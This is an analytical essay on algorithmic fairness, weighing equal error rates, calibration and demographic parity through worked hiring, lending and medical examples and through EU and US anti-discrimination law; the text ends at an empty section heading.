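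Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) give two similar examples in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*. Leading speech recognition systems made twice as many errors with black speakers as with white speakers, and popular image tools were worst at classifying the gender of dark-skinned women. In both cases the likely cause was too little training data from the affected group, which developers can fix. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recommend comparing error rates for such tools because they would not expect the task to be much harder for one group than another. They do expect the distribution of risk to differ across groups.

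Lending lacks these advantages. Barocas and colleagues imagine that most defaults follow a sudden job loss that nobody could have predicted, and that one group holds less secure jobs. Suppose 5% of A and 15% of B will be laid off and default, and a lender can see how secure each occupation is but not who will lose a job. If the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, it lends to everybody in A and nobody in B. The true positive rates (TPRs) are then 100% and 0%, and no further data about the applicants would narrow the gap. To equalize error rates, the lender would have to carry more of the risk of layoffs in B or turn away good borrowers in A. Whether it should do so is a question of responsibility that cannot be settled by comparing error rates.

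### A fair predictor with unequal errors

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness does not require equal error rates. He describes a predictor that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it violates.

Everyone in his example receives a coin at random and is then sent at random to room A or room B. The coins are weighted, and each carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reads the label, reports that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, the results are:

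| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 60% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average score of those whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor fails equalised odds, predictive parity and demographic parity. It also fails to equalise Hellman's ratio, which is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. It satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, calibration. Yet it ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact, and predicts better than any alternative could.

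Both rooms have the same base rate, since half the coins in each land heads, but their error rates differ because room A's coins are easier to call. Most of room A's coins have a chance of heads far from 0.5, while all of room B's are close to it. Error rates depend on where people lie in relation to the cutoff as well as on the cutoff itself, which researchers call the problem of infra-marginality.

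Imposing equalised odds here would not help room B. With coins marked 0.6 and 0.4, no rule can raise the TPR more than 20 percentage points above the FPR. The gap in room A would have to shrink to 20 points or less, so the expected number of mistakes there would rise from 4 to at least 8, and room B would still have at least 8.

The example refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, and Hedden claims no more than that. He grants that race, unlike a randomly assigned room, has been a basis of oppression and affects people's conduct and records. He also offers a version in which real people, whose records may reflect injustice, are divided at random between the two rooms. In that version, the predictor may make more mistakes in one room without being unfair to anyone because of their room.

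That is right, but the example of the rooms still includes no history of injustice. Someone who defends equal error rates from the middle view can accept both versions, because the middle view covers only differences that injustice produced. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness, which is close to Hellman's position. They disagree more sharply about calibration. Hedden thinks it may well be necessary for fairness, since without it the same score would mean different things in different groups, while Hellman regards it as a guide to belief.

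### Filbert's complaint

Long argues directly against equal false positive rates, with an example about grading. A lecturer marks papers from two discussion sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, the numbers are reversed. In each section, one in five of the Bs the lecturer gives should have been an A. Section 1 receives 10 Bs, of which 2 are mistakes, and section 2 receives 20, of which 4 are mistakes. So 10% of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B (2 of 20), compared with 40% in section 2 (4 of 10).

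Filbert, one of the four in section 2, protests that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long replies that the lecturer would have marked his paper the same way there, so Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about how his section was treated. Suppose the lecturer had been harsher with section 1 and given it 12 Bs, 3 of them undeserved. The FPR in section 1 would still be only 15%, but Filbert would have reason to be glad he was in section 2. Long concludes that an unequal FPR gives nobody a reason to wish they were in the other group, and that without such a reason nobody can complain of unfairness between groups.

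His other main argument is that requiring equal FPRs can lead to absurd results. If a government used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equalising the FPRs would require a higher cutoff for black defendants, so fewer of them would get money. In Broward County, the criterion seemed to favour the disadvantaged group only because that group had the higher base rate and a high score counted against defendants.

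Long also explains why equal FPRs seem fair. Suppose 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip that has only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each of them, man or woman, the same one-in-five chance of missing out. Equal FPRs look like this lottery, but a court does not know which defendants are safe to release and can only weigh the risk in each case.

The grading example works because Filbert would have handed in the same paper in either section. But a black defendant who will not reoffend might have had a different criminal record if he were white. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, his record might have been shorter and his score lower, which gives him a reason to prefer being in the other group. Long can answer that this complaint is about the arrests. He accepts that arrest data probably misstate the risk of crime for some groups,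 and thinks courts should correct the scores for this. Equalising the false positive rates is a different adjustment, and would correct the scores by the right amount only by luck.

Long makes other concessions that bring him closer to Barocas and colleagues. He grants that a higher cutoff for black defendants may be justified if detention does more damage to them and their communities, and that each needless detention may do more harm in a community that already suffers many. He would set cutoffs according to these harms and accept whatever error rates result.

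### When equal errors harm both groups

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show the harm equal error rates could do in practice. They used American survey data on about 18,000 adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. Earlier medical research suggests that screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. If doctors used that cutoff for everyone, they would fail to screen 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes.

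A clinic could bring both rates to 0.7% by screening white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. White patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% would then have tests that were not worthwhile for them, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss worthwhile tests, so both groups would be worse off than under the single cutoff. Economists would call the equalised policy Pareto dominated, which *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines as having a feasible alternative that everyone likes at least as much and someone prefers.

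Equal screening rates would cause similar harm. Leaving race out of the estimates would too, because nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test and about 9% of white patients would get a needless one.

Equal error rates need not harm both groups. The clinic could keep the Asian cutoff where it is and lower the white one until it screened nearly every white patient with diabetes. White patients would still get many unnecessary tests and Asian patients would not benefit, so the argument against requiring equal error rates still holds, though it is weaker.

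The larger limitation is that the clinic and its patients want the same thing. The 1.5% cutoff is already the best one for the person being screened, so any move away from it harms them. A bank sets its cutoff in its own interest. In the earlier lending example, it turned away some people whom a loan would have helped on average, and a fairness rule that moved the cutoff could get them loans at the bank's expense. A court's cutoff likewise trades a defendant's freedom against other people's safety.

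The diabetes argument also depends on accurate labels. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues counted people as diabetic if either a blood test or a doctor had identified the disease. When they used doctors' diagnoses alone, the model underestimated everyone's risk, especially that of black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have received a diagnosis. A clinic that relied on those scores with a single cutoff would miss more of the patients whom the health system already served badly.

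### Leaving redistribution to others

If equal error rates are the wrong way to help a disadvantaged group, the help has to come from something else. Hedden compares prediction to congestion pricing. A charge for driving into the city at rush hour takes a larger share of a poor driver's income than of a rich one's. A city could exempt poor drivers, but the charge would then reduce traffic less. Hedden prefers to keep the charge simple and cut income tax for low earners. By the same reasoning, developers should make predictors accurate, and society should address inequality through measures such as reparations, criminal justice reform and taxation. He would also allow a decision maker to apply different cutoffs to different groups, since that changes the decision but not the prediction.

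Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, supports this division of labour with a different argument. He argues that a group's disadvantage with respect to one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. That condition is not met in history 2, where nobody has compensated B for its schools, so an employer there could not rely on the argument.

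Hedden concedes much of this. Reparations may be politically impossible, and neither a company that sells predictors nor a town council that buys one can change the tax code. Even a fair predictor may reinforce stereotypes by drawing attention to group differences. When other remedies are out of reach, he thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself. But he denies that this makes the predictor unfair. That distinction may make little difference to an institution deciding what to do.

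Congestion pricing is also an unusually convenient comparison, because a tax cut can return the money that the charge takes. Nobody can return months of freedom that way. Jobs are also hard to replace with money, as Eidelson (2021) explains in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*. Racial inequality feeds the cycle that Jung and colleagues also discuss, in which employers' low expectations discourage people from acquiring skills. Because social networks are racially segregated, one person's lost job reduces the contacts and information available to others in the group. Eidelson objects to accurate selection because it keeps such patterns going, and even an omniscient employer who hired exactly the best future performers would perpetuate them.

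Eidelson thinks real predictors make matters worse, because members of a disadvantaged group who would perform very well tend to look less like other high performers on paper. A real predictor therefore picks even fewer of them than a perfect one would. For example, the employer with the two-valued score had a wider selection gap than a perfect predictor would have produced. But the objection depends on results, and Eidelson accepts that if a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the original criteria might be better even by his own standard.

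When resources are scarce, it can be impossible to decide how best to use them without also deciding who gets them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and risk arrest. Black residents lived further away on average, so their rides cost more. The most efficient plan got 730 more people to court and gave black residents about 30% of the rides. A plan that gave them half the rides got 710 people there. Of 144 Americans surveyed about a similar choice, only 19% preferred the most efficient plan. The people who design such a programme have to choose between efficiency and distribution themselves, because the rides they allocate are the benefit being distributed.

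### The duty to avoid compounding injustice

Hellman gives the decision maker a reason to act even if other institutions could do more. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) starts from a 1969 American case about a paper company whose seniority system effectively kept black workers out of the better-paid jobs. The court prohibited the system because it carried past discrimination into the present. Hellman generalises the court's reasoning into a duty that applies to anyone dealing with a victim of injustice.

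In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), Hellman says that a person compounds an injustice when they take the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for an action that makes the victim's harm worse. Her clearest case is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that priced accurately would charge Amy more, adding a financial loss to the harm of the abuse. By contrast, Eidelson recounts that Hellman does not think an entrepreneur compounds a robbery by opening a shop near a struggling rival who has been robbed, unless the rival's trouble was a reason for opening it.

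Aliyah's case is closer to history 2. She went to an underfunded school and lacks the skills employers want. An employer who rejects her is responding to her skills and may know nothing about her school. Hellman thinks the employer still compounds the injustice, because it chose its hiring criteria against a background of unequal schooling. The employer bears some responsibility, though less than the state that underfunded the school.

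Darnell's case shows why better data may not help. Employers have discriminated against him, so his salary is low. A lender that wants to avoid relying on income uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment, and chooses credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may well have affected all three. The new predictor could be more accurate than the old one and still put him at a disadvantage because of the same injustice.

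Even a predictor that made no mistakes would compound injustice in all three cases, and it would pass every test of error-rate parity. This affects Hellman's two reasons for examining unequal errors differently. Unequal errors may prompt an institution to look for compounded injustice, but equal errors are no sign that it is absent.

### Who owes the duty, and at whose cost

The duty applies to every employer, lender or insurer that bases a decision on the effects of injustice, even those that had no part in it, so it matters how much the duty demands. Hellman treats compounding as a weighty reason against an action, but one that other reasons can outweigh. For example, someone whose partner is violent because of past abuse is permitted to leave, even though leaving adds to the partner's suffering.

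Suppose Amy's insurer has 1,000 customers, 50 of them victims of abuse. Each victim costs $300 a year in expected claims, and everyone else costs $100. If the insurer ignores abuse when setting prices, it can break even by charging everybody $110, which is only $10 more than each of the other 950 customers costs. But a rival that charges $100 and refuses abuse victims can take all 950, which would leave the first insurer with 50 customers who pay $110 and cost $300 each. Hellman recognizes this problem and concludes that a law binding all insurers may be necessary, as many American states have decided.

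With such a law, the other policyholders pay for Amy's protection much as taxpayers would, so correcting injustice within a decision differs little from redistributing elsewhere. Without a law, the institutions that take the duty seriously bear most of the burden. Barocas and colleagues make a similar point about employers, who may pay to train a promising but underprepared recruit and then lose them to a competitor. They take the middle view to be that some institutions should bear such costs even if they never recover them.

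Hellman accepts that the duty may help only people who fall just short of being hired or getting a loan. In history 2, it might lead the employer to hire some, but probably not all, of the 200 people who would have been qualified if they had gone to better schools. The duty is also a poor guide when a favourable decision would hurt the person it was meant to help, as a loan hurts a borrower who defaults.

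Institutions also rarely know why a particular person lacks skills or money. Hellman replies that they need only good reason to believe injustice was the cause, and that the duty is weaker when they are less sure. An employer can reasonably believe that bad schools explain much of the gap between A and B without knowing whether they explain Aliyah's test result.

Eidelson doubts that the duty is needed. In each of Hellman's examples, somebody makes life harder for a person who is already badly off through no fault of their own, and Eidelson thinks most people would object to that whatever the history. On his view, Aliyah and an applicant who lacks the same skills because of a childhood illness have the same claim to consideration if they are equally badly off. Hellman's duty covers only Aliyah, although Hellman is open to extending it to misfortune. Extending it would remove much of what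 makes the duty a response to injustice, but if Hellman does not extend it, she needs to explain why the source of Aliyah's disadvantage should matter to an employer who did not cause it.

The disagreement affects what an institution would have to find out. On Hellman's account, an employer needs a view about the past, while on Eidelson's it needs to know who is badly off now and whether hiring them would weaken the pattern of inequality. Error rates don't provide the information needed in either case.

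### An objection to the metric or to its use

When labels correctly record an existing inequality, equal error rates cannot remove it. This alone is an objection only to treating the test as sufficient, which Hardt and colleagues warned against when they proposed equalised odds. Barocas and colleagues deny that any statistical criterion can certify a system as fair, and point out that a bank could discourage half of one group from applying without changing its error rates. A test of speech recognition is also not flawed just because it doesn't change school funding.

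Hedden and Long argue instead that fairness does not require equal error rates. If they are right, the criterion's failure to correct injustice is irrelevant. They show that equal error rates are not a universal requirement of fairness, but they do not refute the more modest claim that an unexplained gap in error rates is worth investigating. Both accept some version of that claim.

The charge is more damaging when an institution adopts equalised odds as a binding rule, because the rule can forbid a remedy. Suppose the employer in history 2 can identify every qualified applicant. It hires the 500 in A and the 300 in B, then takes another 200 people from B and trains them. The TPR is 100% in both groups, but the FPR is 0% in A and 29% in B (200 of 700), so the employer violates equalised odds. To comply and keep all its trainees, it would also have to accept 143 unqualified people from A,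 which would reopen a selection gap of 14 points. A rule requiring only equal TPRs would allow the training but give the employer no reason to do it.

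## Equal selection rates and what the law allows

Demographic parity permits the training scheme that equalised odds forbids. An employer in history 2 satisfies it by hiring 500 people from each group, whatever the labels are. Ignoring the labels appeals to people who distrust the records or the history behind them, but the main objections to demographic parity also arise from this.

### Selecting 400 people from each group

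Suppose the employer has 800 places and a predictor that reproduces every label. Without a fairness rule, it accepts the 500 people in A and the 300 in B who are labeled qualified. Demographic parity requires it to accept 400 from each group, so it must turn away 100 people in A who are labeled qualified and accept 100 of the 700 people in B who are labeled unqualified.

How many of those 100 can do the job depends on which history is true. In history 1, prejudiced managers misrecorded 200 of the 700. If nothing else on file distinguishes those 200, a random 100 of the 700 will include about 29 of them (100 × 200/700). In history 2, the records are accurate, so none of the 100 is qualified.

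| | No fairness rule | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from A and B | 500 and 300 | 400 and 400 |
| Qualified people accepted, history 1 | 800 | 729 |
| Qualified people accepted, history 2 | 800 | 700 |
| Share of the qualified accepted from A and B, history 1 | 100% and 60% | 80% and 66% |
| Share of the qualified accepted from A and B, history 2 | 100% and 100% | 80% and 100% |

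In history 1, the rule narrows the gap between the groups' qualified members from 40 points to 14, mostly because more of A's qualified members are rejected. In history 2, it opens a gap of 20 points in the other direction. The rule fixes how many people the employer hires from each group, but the employer still uses the labels to decide which people to hire. With a reliable skills test, all 800 people hired in history 1 could be qualified.

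The stakes are higher in lending. If "qualified" meant "will repay", about 71 of the 100 extra borrowers in B would default in history 1, and all 100 would in history 2. Those defaults would damage the borrowers' credit, as Liu and colleagues modelled.

Demographic parity also doesn't determine how many people are hired in total. The employer could hire 500 from each group, adding 200 people from B, of whom about 57 would be qualified in history 1. It could also hire 300 from each, rejecting 200 qualified people in A without hiring anyone else from B. This second option is levelling down. New Haven, Connecticut, did this when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed others. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024) observe in *Facets of Disparate Impact* that this gave every group the same selection rate of zero.

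### Equal rates among comparable people

A milder rule, conditional demographic parity, requires equal selection rates only among people who share a characteristic that the institution regards as a legitimate reason for treating applicants differently. If L is that characteristic, the rule for a yes-or-no decision is

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, B) for every value l

The employer's original predictor accepted 50% of A and 38% of B. Suppose the firm has two branches, and most members of B live near the west branch, which has fewer vacancies.

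| | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|
| East branch | 450 of 750 (60%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |
| West branch | 50 of 250 (20%) | 110 of 550 (20%) |
| Both | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |

The firm fails demographic parity by 12 points but satisfies the conditional version exactly, since each branch accepts the same share of each group. If B's members live in the west because they prefer it, the firm has a good reply to a complaint from B. If they live there because landlords in the east refused to rent to them, the firm is using the effect of one injustice to justify a second disadvantage.

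Equalised odds is the special case in which the characteristic L is the label itself. An institution's choice of L therefore determines how far the conditional rule defers to the records, from not at all to completely. The rule may correct nothing, even if it is called a form of demographic parity.

### Which gaps justify equal selection

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, ask when fairness requires equal selection rates. They build on a framework by Friedler and colleagues, which separates the traits a decision is about from an institution's measurements of them. Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with. "Life's bias" is their term for whatever affects the abilities people go on to develop, such as the bad schools in history 2. Measurement bias affects the record of those abilities, as in history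 1.

Read literally, the original framework supports equal selection rates only in history 1. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the moral reason for this is responsibility, since it is unfair for people to lose out because of something they did not control. This reason also applies to history 2, because people no more choose their childhood school than they control a prejudiced manager's notes.

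In an example from the researcher Reuben Binns, women have worse loan repayment records than men. Lenders may have forgiven men's late payments more readily, which is measurement bias, or women may have found it harder to pay because they were more often single parents, which is life's bias. If both causes are unjust, it seems arbitrary to correct for only one.

Some influences on people's abilities are not unjust. Some philosophers think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do no wrong, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives their children an advantage. Hertweck and colleagues therefore conclude that an institution should equalise selection rates if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either the measurements are biased or injustice has made the groups' abilities differ.

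They then reject their own rule, using two counterexamples.

The first case concerns a painful and life-shortening congenital disorder. All groups have the same inborn risk, but discrimination has forced mothers in the green group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop it. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. A perfect predictor identifies the pregnancies that need treatment, and doctors treat more green patients than orange ones. The rule requires equal treatment rates, but equalising them would mean either leaving a child to develop the disorder or giving somebody migraines without any benefit. The unequal distribution wrongs no one, because no one has any reason to prefer a different one.

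In the second example, drones rescue people from a flood. The orange group mostly lives in the crowded city and the green group in the suburbs, because both mildly prefer neighbours like themselves. A drone saves more people where more people live, so a system that maximises rescues gives orange residents perhaps ten times the chance of survival. The settlement pattern didn't result from injustice and the measurements aren't biased, yet it seems unfair to abandon the suburbs almost entirely. Hertweck and colleagues admit that this example is less conclusive, and they would settle for a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

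The medical example has the same limitation as the diabetes case in the previous section. The doctor and the patient want the same thing, whereas an applicant whom an employer labels unqualified usually still wants the job. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many decisions are more like the medical treatment than they seem, since admission to a university that is too demanding, or parole for someone who then reoffends, can leave a person worse off.

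They conclude that whether to equalise selection rates depends on both the cause of the gap and what the decision does to each person. In history 2, the case for equal selection rates is therefore much stronger for a job that comes with training than for a loan with a fixed repayment schedule.

### Ranking people within their own circumstances

If the employer in history 2 accepts 100 people with negative labels, it needs a way to choose them. The economist John Roemer proposed one in his 1998 book *Equality of Opportunity*.

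1. List the circumstances for which society does not hold people responsible, such as their parents' income or their school, and sort people into types that share the same circumstances.
2. Attribute the remaining differences within each type to effort.
3. Compare people in different types by rank. Circumstances affect how hard people typically try, so the raw amount of effort is a poor guide. Someone who did better than 90% of their own type counts as having tried as hard as someone who did better than 90% of another.
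4. Make the prospects of people at the same rank as equal as possible.

With a fixed number of places, this means taking the same top share of every type, so if the types are A and B, the employer takes the top 40% of each. If the employer uses a graded score instead of a yes-or-no prediction, the extra people from B are those ranked 301st to 400th, who are probably the easiest to train. Roemer also guards against levelling down. Where full equality would be wasteful, he would raise the average, over all ranks, of the worst-off type's prospects at each rank. He would therefore not reject 200 qualified people in A if doing so benefited nobody.

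Texas has used a version of this rule since 1997. After a federal appeals court stopped the state's universities from considering race in admissions, the legislature guaranteed a place to students who finished in the top tenth of their high school class. The University of Texas at Austin, which had more such applicants than it could take, was later allowed to limit the guarantee to a smaller top share. Students compete for the guarantee only with their classmates, who had the same teachers and courses. The law does not mention race, but many Texas schools enrol mostly one racial group, so the guarantee spreads places more evenly among racial groups than a single statewide ranking by test scores would.

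England did nearly the opposite with similar information in 2020, when the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams. Teachers ranked their pupils, and an algorithm from the exam regulator, Ofqual, converted the ranks into grades that matched each school's past results. A brilliant pupil could not get a top grade at a school that had never produced one. Wachter and colleagues report that the algorithm raised predicted grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools, which had taught a larger share of ethnic minority pupils. After a public outcry, the authorities used teachers' predictions instead. This removed the cap on individual pupils but did not remove the inequality that had held some schools back.

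Both systems used a pupil's rank within a school. Texas guaranteed places to the same share of pupils at every school, whatever the school's past results, while Ofqual used those results to set each school's share of high grades.

Roemer's rule depends heavily on the choice of types. When the school is the type, rank within it reflects talent, luck and family help as well as effort, so a poor pupil at a rich school may work harder than anyone and still miss the top tenth. The guarantee also gives families a reason to choose a weaker school. Using race as the type assumes that everyone in a racial group faced the same circumstances, so the prosperous members of B, who went to good schools, would rank highest and take most of the places meant to make up for bad schools. A student who tops the class at a weak school may also arrive at university without the mathematics that first-year courses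 require.

### Indirect discrimination in European law

*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) explains the two main kinds of discrimination that European Union law prohibits. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, such as hiring only people taller than 180 cm, which excludes most women.

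An institution can rarely justify direct discrimination, but it can justify indirect discrimination by passing a proportionality test. It bears the burden of proving that its rule serves a legitimate aim, that the rule is suitable and necessary for that aim, and that no less harmful means would achieve it.

Wachter and colleagues base their legal argument on the purpose of these prohibitions. They distinguish formal equality, which means treating people alike if they are alike now, from substantive equality, which means removing the disadvantages that made people differ. They read EU law as aiming for substantive equality, so it is supposed to change society and "level the playing field" as well as stop new acts of discrimination.

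An accurate predictor that satisfies a bias-preserving metric can still select groups at unequal rates. Those unequal rates can amount to a prima facie case of discrimination, which stands unless the institution answers it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions about people may have to justify its use, and they recommend bias-transforming metrics instead.

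On this argument, an employer cannot rely on equal error rates to show that it has complied with the law, because a court starts from the disadvantage to the group and then examines the reasons for it. This does not make equalised odds illegal. The need for justification comes from the unequal results, so an employer who never calculated a fairness metric would have to justify them too.

The employer would probably have a much stronger case in court in history 2 than in history 1. In history 1, it would have to defend its use of labels that came from prejudiced managers, which are a poor way to find good staff when a reliable test is available. In history 2, it could say that it hires people who can do the work, though a court might still ask whether it could have taught the missing skills at reasonable cost.

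### Conditional demographic disparity

To help courts and developers measure the disadvantage, Wachter and colleagues propose a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. It starts with a simpler quantity, the group's share of the rejected applicants minus its share of the accepted ones:

DD = P(B | rejected) − P(B | accepted)

The two-branch employer rejected 1,120 people, 620 of them from B, and accepted 880, 380 of them from B. B therefore makes up 55.4% of the rejections and 43.2% of the acceptances, so DD is about 12 points. A positive figure means B has more than its share of the rejections. DD matches the gap in selection rates here only by coincidence.

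The conditional version repeats the calculation among people who are comparable in some respect. A common way to get a single number is to average the results, weighting each subgroup by its size:

CDD = Σ (nᵢ/n) × DDᵢ

B makes up 37.5% of both the accepted and the rejected at the east branch, and 68.75% of both at the west branch. DD is zero at each branch, so CDD is zero. Because CDD is an average, a branch that favoured A could cancel out one that favoured B, so it is safer to report each branch's DD too.

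Wachter and colleagues intend CDD as evidence for a judge, who would still decide which comparisons are fair and whether the employer has justified the remaining disparity. The hardest question is which variable to condition on, and the judge can hear arguments about housing in the east before deciding. As a result, a developer cannot know in advance which value of CDD will satisfy a court.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tried the approach on three standard data sets, covering recidivism, income and law students. They trained classifiers under a demographic parity constraint and examined the results using conditional demographic disparity. The constraint performed differently on each data set, and they concluded that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and the justification. They also note that few European court decisions deal with indirect discrimination by algorithms,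 which leaves much of this argument untested.

### Doubts about parity as a legal standard

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, a 2023 paper by Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, makes a broader criticism. It compares the reasoning behind fairness metrics with that of the EU's Court of Justice and finds that moral assumptions often go unstated in both. Its subtitle adds that the law "is not a decision tree". A court weighs the aim, the alternatives and the harm together, so sorting metrics into acceptable and suspect ones cannot replace its judgement. Wachter and colleagues could accept much of this, since they too leave justification to the judge. The criticism applies mainly to developers who would treat Wachter and colleagues' checklist for choosing a metric as proof of legal compliance.

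Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, disagree more directly about what the law is for. They write about the United Kingdom, whose discrimination law developed alongside the EU's and remains close to it. They think courts at least sometimes accept real differences between people as a legitimate basis for decisions, and that an institution is mainly answerable for false differences its model introduces. They therefore propose that, among people with the same legitimate characteristics, a model's average estimation error should be the same for each group. The error is π̂ − π, where π̂ is the probability the model gives someone and π is the true probability.

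In history 1, a perfect predictor of the labels gives B an average of 30% when the true figure is 50%. The predictor fails because its average error is −20 points for B and zero for A. In history 2, it passes because both errors are zero. The proposal thus separates mismeasured labels from unjustly caused outcomes, which neither equalised odds nor demographic parity can do, but it requires a true probability that nobody observes. Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge this, and see the courts as having a similar task, which is to ask what a faithful model would have done.

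They also warn that enforcing parity where real differences exist could harm the protected group and would most likely be unlawful. That claim is stronger than their evidence for it. British judges have said the ban on indirect discrimination aims for equal results unless the institution can justify the inequality, and Wachter and colleagues say something close to this about EU law. European law also requires equal treatment despite some real differences. Insurers could once charge men and women different prices because their risks differed, but the Court of Justice ended the practice from 2012.

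The ban on direct discrimination is the more serious legal obstacle to demographic parity. Accepting 100 people from B with negative labels instead of 100 from A with positive ones usually requires treating individuals differently because of their group. In Britain, as Sargeant and Magnusson stress, a good motive is no defence to direct racial discrimination, whichever race it favours. But Parliament has made a narrow exception for choosing between equally qualified candidates.

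EU law allows "positive action" for disadvantaged groups, within limits that the Court of Justice set mainly in sex discrimination cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected automatic preference for women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference that allowed exceptions based on an individual man's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred an adequately qualified woman to a better-qualified man. By analogy, an employer that filled 400 places from each group by passing over qualified members of A would probably lose in court, even though this is the most direct way to achieve the substantive equality that positive action is meant to promote.

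### Impact and treatment in American law

American law also distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, but the rules against them now clearly conflict. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group without sufficient reason.

The second idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. The Supreme Court found that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law on employment discrimination, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The black workers had attended segregated and inferior schools, so the case resembles history 2, except that the education they lacked was irrelevant to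 the work.

Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the resulting procedure.

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

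Federal guidelines from 1978 added the rule of thumb that a difference deserves attention when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of another's. The ratio is 38/50, or 76%, for the employer's original predictor and 30/50, or 60%, for a perfect predictor of the labels. Both predictors would attract scrutiny, but neither would be illegal because of its ratio alone. Title VII expressly says that it does not require preferential treatment to correct a statistical imbalance, so American law has never required demographic parity.

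Briscoe and Gebremedhin argue that a ratio of selection rates leaves out the most important legal question, whether the test measures ability to do the job. They propose comparing each group's selection rate with its base rate. The employer's predictor selected 50% of group A, whose base rate is 50%, and 38% of group B, whose base rate is 30%, so on their index it favoured B by 8 points. COMPAS does poorly on this index even if the rearrest labels are correct, because it rated more black defendants higher risk than the police rearrested, and fewer white defendants than they rearrested.

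This index is another bias-preserving metric, because a perfect predictor always scores zero on it. Briscoe and Gebremedhin see that as a merit. A zero score alongside unequal selection rates would suggest that the cause of the disparity lies outside the test, and they think social programmes should then address it. But their index relies on the labels being correct, and *Griggs* required employers to defend the standard itself.

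### The bar on racial classification

The ban on disparate treatment limits how an employer may reduce a gap in selection rates. The 1991 amendments prohibit adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. This rules out the simplest way of achieving demographic parity in hiring and the adjustment that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalised odds, because both set cutoffs by group.

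New Haven firefighters tested how far the ban extends in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city said it discarded the exam results to avoid a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who had done well. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, and New Haven lacked one.

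The Constitution adds a further limit when a government classifies people by race. Courts apply "strict scrutiny", which means the government must have a compelling reason and use the narrowest means available. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at the University of North Carolina and at Harvard, which is bound by similar rules because it takes federal money. The Court objected that the racial categories were crude and that the programmes had no logical end point. It accepted remedying specific, unlawful past discrimination as a compelling reason, but not remedying discrimination in society at large. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

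In history 1, the employer's own managers broke the law, so there is an identifiable violation to remedy. In history 2, the wrong occurred in schools the employer did not run, so a racial preference in hiring would respond to injustice in society at large. The ruling concerned universities, but it makes such preferences harder to defend elsewhere.

### Federal policy since April 2025

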